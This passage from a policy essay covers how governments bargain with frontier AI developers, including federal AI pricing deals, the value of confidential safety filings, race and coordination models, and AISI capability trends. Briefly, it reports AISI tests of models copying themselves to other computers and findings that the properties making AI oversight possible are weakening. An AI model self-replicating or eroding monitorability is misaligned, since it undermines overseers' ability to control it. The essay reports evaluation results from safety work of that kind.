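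The two courts also disagreed about what kind of power the government had used. The California judge called the measures an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power". The majority in Washington said the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential. On the majority's view, a buyer that fails to get a term can respond with a security designation. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same treatment. That would give the Pentagon a strong bargaining position against every supplier, even one with no close rival.

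Anthropic's government business has grown outside the Pentagon. Anthropic reports in *Expanding our partnership with GSA* (2026) that about 500 federal, state and local organizations use Claude and that use by federal civilian agencies rose about 20-fold in a year. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its own platform in February, as soon as Trump gave the order, but signed a new discount agreement with the company in October. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, describes Anthropic's relations with officials outside the Pentagon as apparently solid. A threat to take the government's business elsewhere is weaker when other agencies keep buying.

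### A dollar per agency

GSA's OneGov programme is meant to solve that problem by having the whole federal government buy as one customer. Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026) reports that in August 2025 OpenAI and then Anthropic offered their products for $1 per agency, and Google followed at 47 cents. In September xAI set a price of 42 cents for 18 months, the longest term of any OneGov AI deal at that point, according to Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI*.

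No agency would choose a model to save 58 cents, so this was not really a price war. The developers nearly gave their products away and got several million government users in return. The table lists those prices beside the ones in GSA's *Buy SI*, a purchasing page whose title uses the administration's preferred term, super intelligence.

| Developer | Price in 2025 | Price listed on 25 November 2026 |
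|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 per agency | 40% off usage until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, argued in March that the first prices were a trap. In her account, set out in FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending*, staff get used to a nearly free product and build their work around it, so the agency finds it hard to leave when it has to renew at full cost. She pointed out that federal purchasing rules include a warning about suppliers who price below cost to get in. "The leverage agencies have today will not survive renewal," she wrote, and she urged them to secure terms while they could still walk away.

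GSA's officials see the trial period differently. Laura Stanton, who runs its purchasing service, says that agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a long acquisition, and that paying by use is the next logical step. She also argues that the government gets more from OneGov because it loses leverage when each agency buys separately. Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said that after a year of use, suppliers could show the government what its usage cost them, and both sides could base their negotiations on facts.

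The renewals so far support parts of both arguments. OpenAI's and Anthropic's prices rose sharply, as Tillipman predicted, though the $1 price was never likely to last. But the new agreements have no minimum spend, so agencies can shift work between suppliers without breaking a contract. According to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI must also give GSA data on usage and savings, and has agreed to "most-favored pricing protections". Such clauses usually promise that no comparable customer gets a better price.

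The discounts are hard to judge because GSA's announcement of OpenAI's deal gives no list price. A smaller discount can be the cheaper deal, since 40% off a price of $8 is $4.80, while 50% off a price of $10 is $5. A percentage discount also doesn't cap the bill. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that usage pricing makes costs hard to predict, because suppliers don't make clear how they count and bill tokens. GSA puts its savings from OneGov's AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, or roughly $400 for each of the 3.5 million employees with access. Token Runner says GSA measured these savings against list prices. If so, the figure includes money that agencies might never have spent.

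### What it is worth to know the runner-up

GSA and the Pentagon both needed to know how good the next-best supplier was. Safety filings could help with that, and the earlier pricing example shows how much. Without a useful alternative, the government pays 70 for a model that is worth 100 to it and costs 40 to supply, so it is 30 better off.

Suppose a rival offers its model for 40. Officials think it equally likely that this model is worth 85 or 45 to them, so buying it would leave them either 45 or 5 better off, an average of 25. If they have to break off talks with the leading developer to buy it, they would give up a gain of 30 for an average gain of 25. The leading developer can therefore ignore a threat to do so, and the price stays at 70.

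Now suppose a confidential test reveals the rival's true quality. If the rival's model is worth 85, the government can credibly threaten to switch for a gain of 45, and the leading developer must cut its price to 55 to keep the sale. If the model is worth only 45, the price stays at 70 and the government's gain stays at 30. The government's average gain rises from 30 to 37.5, so the test is worth 7.5 as long as the leading developer believes the result.

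A less accurate test is worth much less. If it is right 80% of the time, a good result means that the rival's deal is worth 0.8 × 45 + 0.2 × 5, or 37, on average. The government gains 37 after a good result and 30 after a bad one, so the test is worth 3.5. If it is right 60% of the time, a good result raises the rival's deal only to 29, which is still less than 30, so the test is worth nothing. Many cyber tests are too small to separate close competitors, and an agency that relied on one could easily gain nothing from it.

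The cost of changing suppliers matters even more. If moving to the rival's model would cost the government 15 in retraining and rebuilt systems, the good version of the rival's deal is worth 30 instead of 45, and even a perfect test makes no difference to the price. This example illustrates Tillipman's argument and the Pentagon's position in February. Officials already believed the other companies were "just behind". Measuring the gap precisely would not have helped them much, because replacing Claude on classified networks took more than six months.

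The calculation is different if the government already uses the rival's model and can keep using it during the talks, because the price then moves with every change in the rival's value. The price would be 57.5 without a test, 47.5 after a good result and 67.5 after a bad one. The last two average 57.5, so the test saves nothing on average. Such a government would also have a fair idea of the rival's quality from daily use, as Michael did by September.

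Agencies have cheaper ways to find the runner-up among models already on sale than reading safety filings. GSA offers them an evaluation suite called USAi, and usage pricing lets them try two suppliers on the same work for the cost of the tokens. Filings are more useful for unreleased models. Civilian agencies can wait for those models to come out, because their new contracts let them switch when a better one arrives. The Pentagon has more reason to want advance notice, since preparing a supplier for classified work is slow. The government spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before granting it a top-secret facility clearance.

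A filing would have helped the Pentagon most in its dispute with Anthropic if officials had used it long before the dispute began. If testers had told the Pentagon early in 2025 that a rival's coming model would match Claude, officials could have started clearing the rival's model for classified networks then. A year later, Hegseth's remark about other vendors would have carried more weight. But the testers would have had to notice a purchasing problem before the buyers did, and they would have needed permission to tell them.

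Incident reports could also change the ranking, and not always to the government's benefit. Suppose the rival's model is worth 85 based on its abilities, but a confidential report shows a failure that would cost the department 25 to guard against. The rival's deal is now worth 20, so the price goes back to 70. Officials have avoided a bad purchase but lost their best argument for a discount.

### What hospitals and defense contracts show

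The best measured evidence that outside information changes negotiated prices comes from American hospitals. In *Transparency and Negotiated Prices* (2020), Grennan and Swanson studied hospitals that gained access to a database of what other hospitals paid for the same supplies. They could separate the effect of the information from general price trends because hospitals joined at different times. They looked most closely at coronary stents, small tubes that hold arteries open.

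Prices fell after hospitals got access to data on what other hospitals paid. The reductions came mainly at hospitals that had been paying more than their peers, and on the brands they bought in large volumes. Hospitals that learned they were already getting a good price gained no leverage. Among other supplies, the effects were largest for products that doctors choose themselves, such as implants. The savings were a few percent of the price. Grennan and Swanson conclude that the pattern is consistent with buyers having known too little about what suppliers would accept.

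The hospitals learned prices, which safety filings do not contain. A closer equivalent for AI would be a record of what banks, hospitals and foreign governments pay OpenAI and Anthropic. The most-favoured clause in OpenAI's deal may be a partial substitute, but GSA would need to know other customers' prices to enforce it. Federal agencies would also gain less from comparing prices with each other, because OneGov offers them all the same discount, so fewer overpay out of ignorance.

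US defense contracting shows what a buyer can do when it knows a seller's costs but has no other good supplier. Since the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, companies have had to give the government cost data for many large contracts and certify that the data are accurate, complete and current. If the data are not, the government can reduce the price afterwards. The rule exempts contracts with adequate price competition, so it applies mostly where the government lacks a good alternative.

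Certified data can remove a supplier's information rent, which in the pricing example lowers the price from 80 to 70. Lowering it further to 55 requires a rival supplier. The Pentagon had no such rival when it negotiated with Lockheed Martin, the only maker of the F-35 fighter. In November 2016, after more than a year of talks over 57 aircraft had failed to produce an agreement, the Pentagon set a price of about $6.1 billion on its own authority.

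Suppliers can also withhold cost data when the law does not require them to share it. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general examined 47 parts sold by TransDigm, a maker of aircraft parts, and reported that the company had earned excess profits on 46 of them. TransDigm was the only manufacturer of most of the parts and had refused nearly all of contracting officers' requests for cost data. It refunded $16.1 million after a congressional hearing.

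The law also exempts commercial products and services from these rules, which covers AI developers because they sell their models to the public. If GSA wants to know what it costs OpenAI to serve a federal agency, it has to negotiate for the figures. It is more likely to get them while agencies can still switch to Claude or Gemini.

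## Partnership talks and the control of what rivals learn about each other

Governments also make deals with AI developers in which they buy nothing. They sign testing agreements and partnership memoranda, ask for voluntary safety commitments, and negotiate over which customers get a new model first. In return, officials can offer faster clearance for a release, public approval, or knowledge about the other developers. Only the last of these comes from seeing every developer's safety filings.

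### Who gets a new model first

Executive Order 14409 lets developers "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for early access to covered frontier models. The partners are mainly a developer's customers, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that early access should promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. It gives no criteria for choosing partners and does not specify who decides if the government and the developer disagree.

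Accounts conflict over who decides which customers get early access to new models. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reported that the Trump administration had approved the roughly 20 customers that got GPT-5.6 first in June. But the OpenAI statement quoted by Fortune (2026) mentioned only informing the government of their participation. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited unnamed sources who said that future releases would need explicit government approval of the partners. A White House official denied giving approvals and told CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

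*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that roughly 100 organizations had access by August, and that no criteria had yet been published. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. The unpublished framework may not settle much, since people briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. Developers also still run their own programmes. GPT-6 Astra went first to organizations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

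The companies that negotiate with the White House know more about these rules than their smaller competitors do. The AI Now Institute names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among those allowed to see the framework. More than 25 organizations asked the White House to publish it, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Protect Democracy sued to enforce its own request for information about it, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

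Control over early access to models gives officials something to bargain with. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that partner selection could create a tiered system in which some companies get the most capable models before others. The Center for American Progress points out that a president could hold back one developer's model while letting a competitor release its own. Officials could use both of these chokepoint powers without reading any safety filings.

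Knowing every developer's plans could make those powers more effective. Suppose officials want a developer to add a safeguard that would cost it 25, and offer to clear its model two weeks sooner if it agrees. The two weeks are worth 30 to the developer if a rival is about to launch, because it would otherwise lose customers, and 10 if no rival is close. If the developer thinks the two cases are equally likely, it values the offer at 20 and refuses. It would accept if officials could convince it that a rival was about to launch.

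Officials could probably have known this in June, because they were talking to OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, and both companies announced limited releases on the same day. No public account describes an official telling either company about the other's plans, or using any developer's safety filing in this way.

### The agency as go-between

The sociologist Georg Simmel described this position in *Sociology* (1908), calling someone who profits from a rivalry between two others the *tertius gaudens*, or "third who rejoices". A shopper benefits this way when two merchants compete for the same sale. Simmel distinguished this person from a mediator, who helps the rivals agree, and from a ruler who stirs up the conflict on purpose. The third party's advantage disappears if the rivals settle their differences.

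Ronald Burt's *Structural Holes* (1992) applied the idea to networks. A structural hole is a gap between people or firms that would gain from dealing with each other but don't. A broker who bridges the gap learns things from both sides early and can decide what to pass on. Burt noted that the broker may pass on accurate, ambiguous or distorted information.

Competition law helps limit what AI developers learn about each other. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating on safety even where it would be lawful and useful. Anthropic asked US regulators in 2024 to clarify what the law allows. Developers also have commercial reasons not to tell a competitor that a safeguard has failed or when a model will be ready. An agency can learn these things from each developer, although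 developers do share some information with each other directly.

The order tells officials to share their assessments of models' cyber abilities with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which leaves officials some choice about what to pass on. It requires protections for the models developers hand over, including limits on use and disclosure. A developer could therefore object if officials showed its results to a competitor, but the wording would probably not stop officials from telling a competitor that it was behind.

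### What an official can tell a developer

An official who has every developer's safety filings can tell one developer how it compares with the others, what they have agreed to, or whether they are keeping their promises. The official can also withhold this information. The developer cannot see its rivals' filings, so the official's bargaining power depends largely on whether the developer has another way to check.

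| What the official tells the developer | How it could help the government | How the developer could check |
|---|---|---|
| Its safeguards are worse than a rival's | Makes refusing an improvement harder to defend | Test the rival's public models |
| The other developers have agreed | Makes holding out look risky | Wait for a public signature |
| The others are keeping their promises | Removes a reason to cut corners | Ask a shared outside auditor |
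| Nothing | Leaves it unsure of its position | Look at what the official has disclosed before |

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies claims that a speaker can make without penalty and a listener cannot check. The further apart their interests are, the less the listener can learn from such claims, and beyond a certain point the listener should ignore them. An official who wants a developer to sign an agreement also wants it to believe that the others have signed, whether or not they have. The Pentagon's claim that Anthropic's rivals had accepted its terms was open to doubt for this reason.

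The official has more reason to be truthful if the developer might later discover a lie. Suppose a signature is worth 10 to the official, and a developer that catches a lie will stop believing the official, who would then lose 30 in later talks. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, the expected loss from lying is 15, which is more than the signature is worth, so the official would tell the truth. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is only 6, so the official would lie, and the developer should ignore the claim even when it is true. Claims about signatures are easier to believe than claims about confidential tests because signatures usually become public. An official who expects to leave government soon has less to lose from being caught.

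Telling a developer that the others have agreed can be effective even if the agency has no secret information. Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out of the voluntary framework to face informal pressure or reputational damage, particularly as their peers take part.

Proof would make developers believe an official's claims, but it would also let them draw conclusions from the official's silence. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that if a seller can prove a product is good, buyers will take silence as a sign that it is not. Similarly, if an official always shows developers proof when they are behind, a developer that hears nothing can conclude that it is not behind, and it will bargain harder. To keep developers guessing, the official must also stay silent when the news would help the government. A strict rule against disclosing any company's results makes this easier,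 but it also prevents the official from using the results to put pressure on anyone.

### When knowing the score makes a race more dangerous

Whether disclosure helps the government also depends on how developers respond. A developer that learns it is slightly behind its rivals might improve its safeguards, but it might also skip tests to catch up.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the second possibility in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build a very powerful AI, and the first to finish wins. Each team has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The model also includes enmity between teams,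 and at maximum enmity a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams with maximum enmity know each other's capabilities. The leader can set its safety level no higher than its lead, because otherwise the other team could overtake it. If its lead is 0.1, it chooses a safety level of 0.1 and runs a 90% risk of disaster. If its lead is 0.8, the risk is 20%. The table shows the average risk under different assumptions at the model's equilibrium, where each team makes its best choice given the other's.

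| Range of possible capability | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Each knows only its own capability | Each knows both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Maximum | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0 to 4 | Maximum | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0 to 1 | Half the maximum | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in all three cases. When capabilities vary widely, a team that knows only its own high capability can afford to be careful, but learning that its rival is almost as good makes it hurry. When enmity is lower, learning the rival's capability can reduce the average risk, because a leader with a comfortable margin finds out that it can slow down. (It is still riskier than if neither team knew anything.)

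*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, examines the same question for competing states and also finds that the effect of information on risk depends on the conditions of the race. For a safety agency, the size of the gap between developers matters most. Telling a developer that it has a large lead may make it more careful, but telling two developers that they are level could be the most dangerous thing the agency does.

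The model leaves out a lot. It has one race with one winner, and customers never reward safety. Real developers release AI models every few months and lose business when their products misbehave. They also know roughly from public tests how they compare with rivals.

### When feedback makes firms try harder

Economists have studied a related question in contests where only the organizer can see the score. In *Information Feedback in a Dynamic Tournament* (Aoyagi, 2010), competitors work in stages for a prize, and the organizer chooses how much to reveal after each stage. Competitors work harder when they learn that the contest is close, because a little extra effort could decide the result. If they learn that the gap is wide, both sides ease off because the leader is unlikely to be caught.

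The organizer has to weigh the extra effort in close contests against the lost effort in lopsided ones. Aoyagi shows that the balance depends on how quickly extra effort becomes harder. Suppose another hour of work is worth 30 to each firm if the contest is close and 10 if it is not, and the two cases are equally likely. Firms that don't know which case they are in act as if the hour were worth 20.

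If the cost of each additional hour rises steadily, disclosure does not change average effort. If it rises faster and faster, learning that the contest is close adds less effort than learning that it is lopsided removes. For example, if an additional hour costs *h*²/20 after *h* hours, firms that know the score work about 24.5 hours in a close contest and 14.1 in a lopsided one. That averages 19.3 hours, compared with 20 if the organizer says nothing. If the cost of each additional hour rises more and more slowly, disclosure increases average effort.

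Studies of real people have also found that telling them how they compare with others can either raise or lower their performance. In *The Importance of Relative Performance Feedback Information*, Azmat and Iriberri (2010) studied a Spanish high school that for one year told students how their grades compared with the class average. Grades rose by about 5%. But in *Rank Incentives*, Barankay (2012) found that furniture salespeople sold about 11% more after their employer stopped telling them how they ranked. Students and salespeople are not much like AI companies, but these results are a reason not to assume that a developer will respond to a poor ranking by doing better.

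These models suggest that an agency should treat information about safety and capability differently. The agency wants developers to put more effort into safeguards, so it has good reason to tell a developer that its safeguards are slightly worse than a rival's. If they are far worse, a list of specific fixes may help more than a ranking. News that a rival has a slightly more capable model could set off the race that Armstrong and colleagues describe. A negotiator may be tempted to use that news anyway, because a worried developer is more likely to make concessions.

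### "We will if they will"

The agency can gain from bringing developers together as well as from keeping them apart. Obstfeld (2005) called a broker who connects others the *tertius iungens*, or "third who joins", and found in a study of a car manufacturer that people who liked to play this role were more involved in innovation. A safety agency could play it by assuring each developer that the others were keeping a shared promise.

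Suppose two developers are deciding whether to delay their next models by a month for more safety tests. If both delay, each gets 10. If neither does, each gets 6. If only one delays, it gets 2 and the other gets 8. Each would rather delay if the other does, but it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will. An agency that has seen both companies' schedules and test plans could give them that confidence. Each developer would then get 10 instead of 6, and the public would get safer models, without any threat or payment.

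The problem is harder if a developer that breaks the promise gets 12 instead of 8. Releasing early is then better for it whatever the other developer does, so assurance about a single month is not enough. A lasting agreement could still work if the agency catches cheating and the other developer then stops cooperating too. A developer that cheats gains 2 in each month before it is caught and loses 4 in each month afterwards.

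If there is a 10% chance each month that events make the agreement irrelevant, cheating is not worthwhile as long as the agency catches it within ten months. If the chance is 50%, the agency has to catch it within one month. AI developers replace their models often, so one test before each release would not be enough, and an agency would need regular access to their work.

Developers already make some of their promises conditional on what others do. In its 2025 Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed. An agency with access to both companies' safeguards could check this better than OpenAI, and might prevent OpenAI from lowering its standards because of a mistaken belief about a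 rival.

Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a more formal arrangement in *Coordinated Pausing*. When a model shows dangerous capabilities in tests, its developer pauses some of its work, other developers pause related work, and all of them resume only after taking adequate precautions. In one version, a single auditor tests every participant's models. A safety agency that sees every developer's safety filings could fill that role. Developers would then have a reason to want the agency to see all the filings, including their own.

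The agency could ask for something in return, such as earlier access to models or stronger safeguards. How much it could get would depend on whether the developers had another way to check on each other. The outside auditors that six companies agreed to hire in September could become an alternative, especially if several companies chose the same auditor.

Companies that coordinate through a broker can still violate antitrust law. Toys "R" Us passed assurances between toy makers, including Mattel and Hasbro, which agreed to restrict what they sold to warehouse clubs if their competitors did the same. In 2000, a federal appeals court upheld a finding that this was an illegal agreement among the toy makers. A promise to test models more thoroughly is easier to defend than a boycott, but a joint delay still restricts what customers can buy. Felstead lists output restrictions among the main legal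 concerns. Informal encouragement from officials may not protect the companies. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that tacit approval by government employees gave oil companies no immunity.

The White House task force has an advantage here that CAISI lacks, because one of its leaders chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law. He could help reassure developers that the commission would not challenge a particular safety agreement, though he could not bind private plaintiffs or foreign regulators. His legal authority would give that reassurance its weight, and the agency's knowledge of the companies would help make the agreement work.

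### Britain's memoranda

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology is well placed to combine these roles because it houses AISI and signs the government's partnership memoranda with developers. The memoranda are not legally binding.

The department and Anthropic signed their memorandum in February 2025. They agreed to look for ways to use Claude in public services and to continue Anthropic's work with AISI. OpenAI's memorandum followed in July and covers possible investment in British data centres, the use of AI in areas such as justice and education, and more sharing of technical information with the government. In Google DeepMind's memorandum, from December 2025, the company promises British scientists priority access to some of its research tools and agrees to expand its joint safety research with AISI.

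The government published these documents, so before Google DeepMind signed, it could read what Anthropic and OpenAI had accepted. An official who told the company that others had agreed could point to the text. The public text made that claim easy to believe, so AISI's confidential knowledge added nothing to it.

AISI's test results could have helped the department decide which company's promises were worth most, for instance by showing whose model was likely to be best for a public service. But using those results to pressure a company would have been risky. Britain wants these partnerships partly for access to unreleased models, and a developer that saw its test results used against it could stop providing access. Britain's position is even weaker if Washington objects to that access. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), it was still unclear in October whether the US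 framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

Britain may get more from being a trusted source of evidence about developers. Anthropic, for example, cited AISI's testing when it defended Fable's safeguards in June. A developer that expects to need such support has a reason to keep AISI well informed. AISI could offer the same service to several developers that want proof of each other's conduct, but they would have to believe that it would report a company's broken promise even if its department wanted that company to build a new data centre.

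## Predicting what the industry will do

Good predictions help a negotiator decide how long a contract to sign and which terms are worth insisting on. An agency with every developer's safety filings might try to predict what models will be able to do, when releases and incidents will happen, or which policy positions companies will take. The filings contain useful evidence about capabilities, some about releases and incidents, and very little about policy positions.

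### What pooling adds

Suppose five developers each estimate when AI will first run a year-long research project without human help, and each estimate is typically wrong by six months. An agency that averages the five should do better, because one company's optimism partly cancels another's caution. The improvement depends on how far the companies make the same mistakes. If *n* estimates each have a typical error of *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, the average has a typical error of

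*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*)

If the errors are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the average of five estimates is off by 2.7 months. If *r* is 0.6, the average is off by about 4.9 months, and averaging estimates from an unlimited number of developers would only reduce that to 4.6.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI developers, but it is probably high. The developers draw on the same research, staff and chip makers, so what surprises one company often surprises the rest. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did far better on AISI's cyber tasks than past trends implied. A forecaster who had extended those trends would have underestimated both models, and averaging the two forecasts would not have canceled the errors.

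Suppose a department expects a much better model in 12 months and wants to be 84% sure that its current contract will end before the model arrives. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, the contract has to end one typical error before the expected date. With a single developer's estimate, the department can sign for six months. With the pooled estimate, it can sign for about nine months if *r* is 0, but only about seven if *r* is 0.6, and one extra month of commitment will not get it much of a discount.

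Comparing the developers' plans may be more useful than averaging them. A government worried about a dangerous capability wants to know when the first developer will reach it. Suppose the five expect to reach it in 3, 6, 8, 11 and 17 months. The average is nine months, but the first model is due in three, and only someone with all five plans would know that.

This advantage depends on keeping the leader in view. If the agency loses sight of the company that is eight months away, its answer is still three months, but losing the one that is three months away doubles the answer to six. AISI could easily lose sight of a leader because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it relies on the companies' goodwill.

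### Evidence from bank examiners

No one has published a test of whether safety filings improve forecasts about AI. The closest evidence comes from banking. American examiners gave every bank a confidential rating from 1 to 5, called CAMEL after the things they judged: capital, assets, management, earnings and liquidity. A 5 meant they thought the bank had a high probability of failing.

Peek, Rosengren and Tootell (1999), in *Is Bank Supervision Central to Central Banking?*, calculated the share of all bank assets held by banks with a rating of 5, which no bank could have worked out from its own files. They then looked at forecasts of US unemployment and inflation one to four quarters ahead, made by three commercial forecasters and the Federal Reserve's staff. If the ratings contained nothing new, they should have been unrelated to the forecasters' mistakes.

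The ratings were strongly connected to the forecast errors. When the share of assets in banks rated 5 was one percentage point higher, forecasters underestimated unemployment four quarters ahead by more than 0.25 percentage points and overestimated inflation by 1.33 points. This connection seems to have come from the secret part of the ratings. When Peek and his co-authors added public measures of the banks' health to the calculation, only one of the 40 estimates for those measures was statistically significant. The ratings still predicted the errors in unemployment forecasts at every horizon, though for inflation they were significant only at four quarters.

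The Federal Reserve's forecasts had the same errors as the private ones, because most of the staff who wrote them were not allowed to see the ratings. Members of the committee that sets interest rates did have access, and the ratings seem to have influenced their votes. As the share of assets in the worst banks went from 0.3% to 1.9%, with other variables at their averages, the chance that a member would vote for tighter policy fell from nearly 40% to under 10%. The chance of a vote for looser policy rose from under 5% to 23%. The pattern held even without 1988 to 1991, when bank troubles were at their worst.

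This study is the best real evidence for the cross-company view. Confidential files on a whole industry contained information that professional forecasters had missed, and senior officials acted on it. But Peek and colleagues matched the ratings to errors that forecasters had already made, which is easier than predicting them. The ratings also covered thousands of banks, so one bank's oddities hardly mattered, whereas an agency with five AI developers could be misled by one unusual developer. And the Federal Reserve did not need the banks' agreement to change interest rates, so the study does not show that the information would have helped it in a negotiation.

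The study also suggests that a forecaster needs to know how examiners reached their ratings, as well as the ratings themselves. Among the 50 largest banks, a rating of 4 also predicted errors in inflation forecasts, possibly because examiners were reluctant to give a very large bank the lowest rating. After the financial crisis, the same economists, Peek, Rosengren and Tootell, found in *Is Financial Stability Central to Central Banking?* (2009) that supervisors' information about the risk of contagious bank failures could also improve economic forecasts.

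Bank supervisors did worse at predicting what would happen to banks than at predicting the economy from bank ratings, and predicting what happens to banks is closer to what an AI agency would have to do. *Comparing Market and Supervisory Assessments of Bank Performance* (Berger, Davies and Flannery, 2000) compared supervisors' confidential assessments of large US bank holding companies with the judgment of stock and bond markets. The supervisors were generally less accurate than either market at predicting changes in a bank's performance, except when they had recently inspected the bank. Supervisors and bond rating agencies each had some information that would have helped the other.

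The exception for recent inspections makes sense because a bank's condition can change fast. *How Might Financial Market Information Be Used for Supervisory Purposes?* notes that assessments can become outdated quickly if examiners visit infrequently, and that supervisors developed ways to monitor banks between visits. AI models change faster than banks. An agency that has just tested every developer's next model has the same advantage as an examiner who has just inspected a bank, but a few months later it may know less than an attentive customer.

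In 2009, regulators tested the 19 largest US bank holding companies against the same hypothetical recession. Each company estimated its own losses, and examiners checked those estimates against other companies' estimates and their own models. Regulators projected losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten of the companies to raise a total of about $75 billion. Comparing the companies helped regulators decide how much to ask of each one. The companies complied because regulators had legal power over them and the Treasury was ready to put in capital, on its own terms, if private investors would not.

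### AISI's trends and public forecasts

AISI has done more than any other safety agency to identify trends by testing many companies' models. *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that AISI shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies for its first two years. The full report, from December 2025, combined results from different developers without naming them. The best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour in late 2023, but did so more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. The success rate on tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI warned that the report "should not be read as a forecast".

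AISI's trend for cyber abilities uses a method that METR developed. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. It then works out the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finally, it fits a curve to the best models' results over time to estimate how quickly that length doubles.

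Other groups have published doubling times. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by Lyptus Research, which tested models on hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks. For models that can complete a one-hour task today, the table shows how long a task they could complete in a year if each trend continued.

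| Estimate | Type of task | Doubling time | Task length after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 8 months | 2.8 hours |
| Lyptus Research, for the period since 2024 | Cyber | 5.7 months | 4.3 hours |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 hours |
| METR's data, for the period since late 2024 | Software | 4.2 months | 7.2 hours |

AISI's February estimate falls between the two outside estimates, and it differs from each by less than AISI revised its estimate between November and February. So early access to every developer's models did not lead AISI to a very different view of the pace of progress. The February estimate was also fairly uncertain, because AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and dropping a single model from the data could move the doubling time to anywhere between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

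Then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its longest tasks had become too easy to measure the two models properly. Public forecasters have the same difficulty. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results for public models in November, and its full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Epoch AI's June estimate, based only on published scores, showed the same jump as AISI's tests, but it came about a month after AISI published its results and longer after AISI first had access to the model.

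In July, AISI estimated that downloadable models trailed private ones in cyber abilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap stays the same, an ability that a developer released in June would appear in a downloadable model between October and January. A government could use this estimate to decide how much to concede for restricted access to a new model, since the restriction may not matter for long. But AISI compared models whose release dates were public, and an outside group could have run the same tests.

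One of AISI's predictions has already been partly checked. In May 2026 the institute described how AI systems might become harder to oversee. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported from AISI's pre-release tests that many of the properties that make oversight possible were weakening, as the institute had predicted, some of them "faster than we anticipated".

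### Models still inside the companies

A forecaster who relies on the models that agencies have tested may be working from old ones. According to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post about a letter from AISI to the British prime minister, companies use their most capable models internally for months before any government tester gets access. In the pooling example, averaging five correlated estimates improved the forecast by about one month. Seeing the best models three months late could easily worsen it by more than that.

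*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's researchers reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the tests. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.

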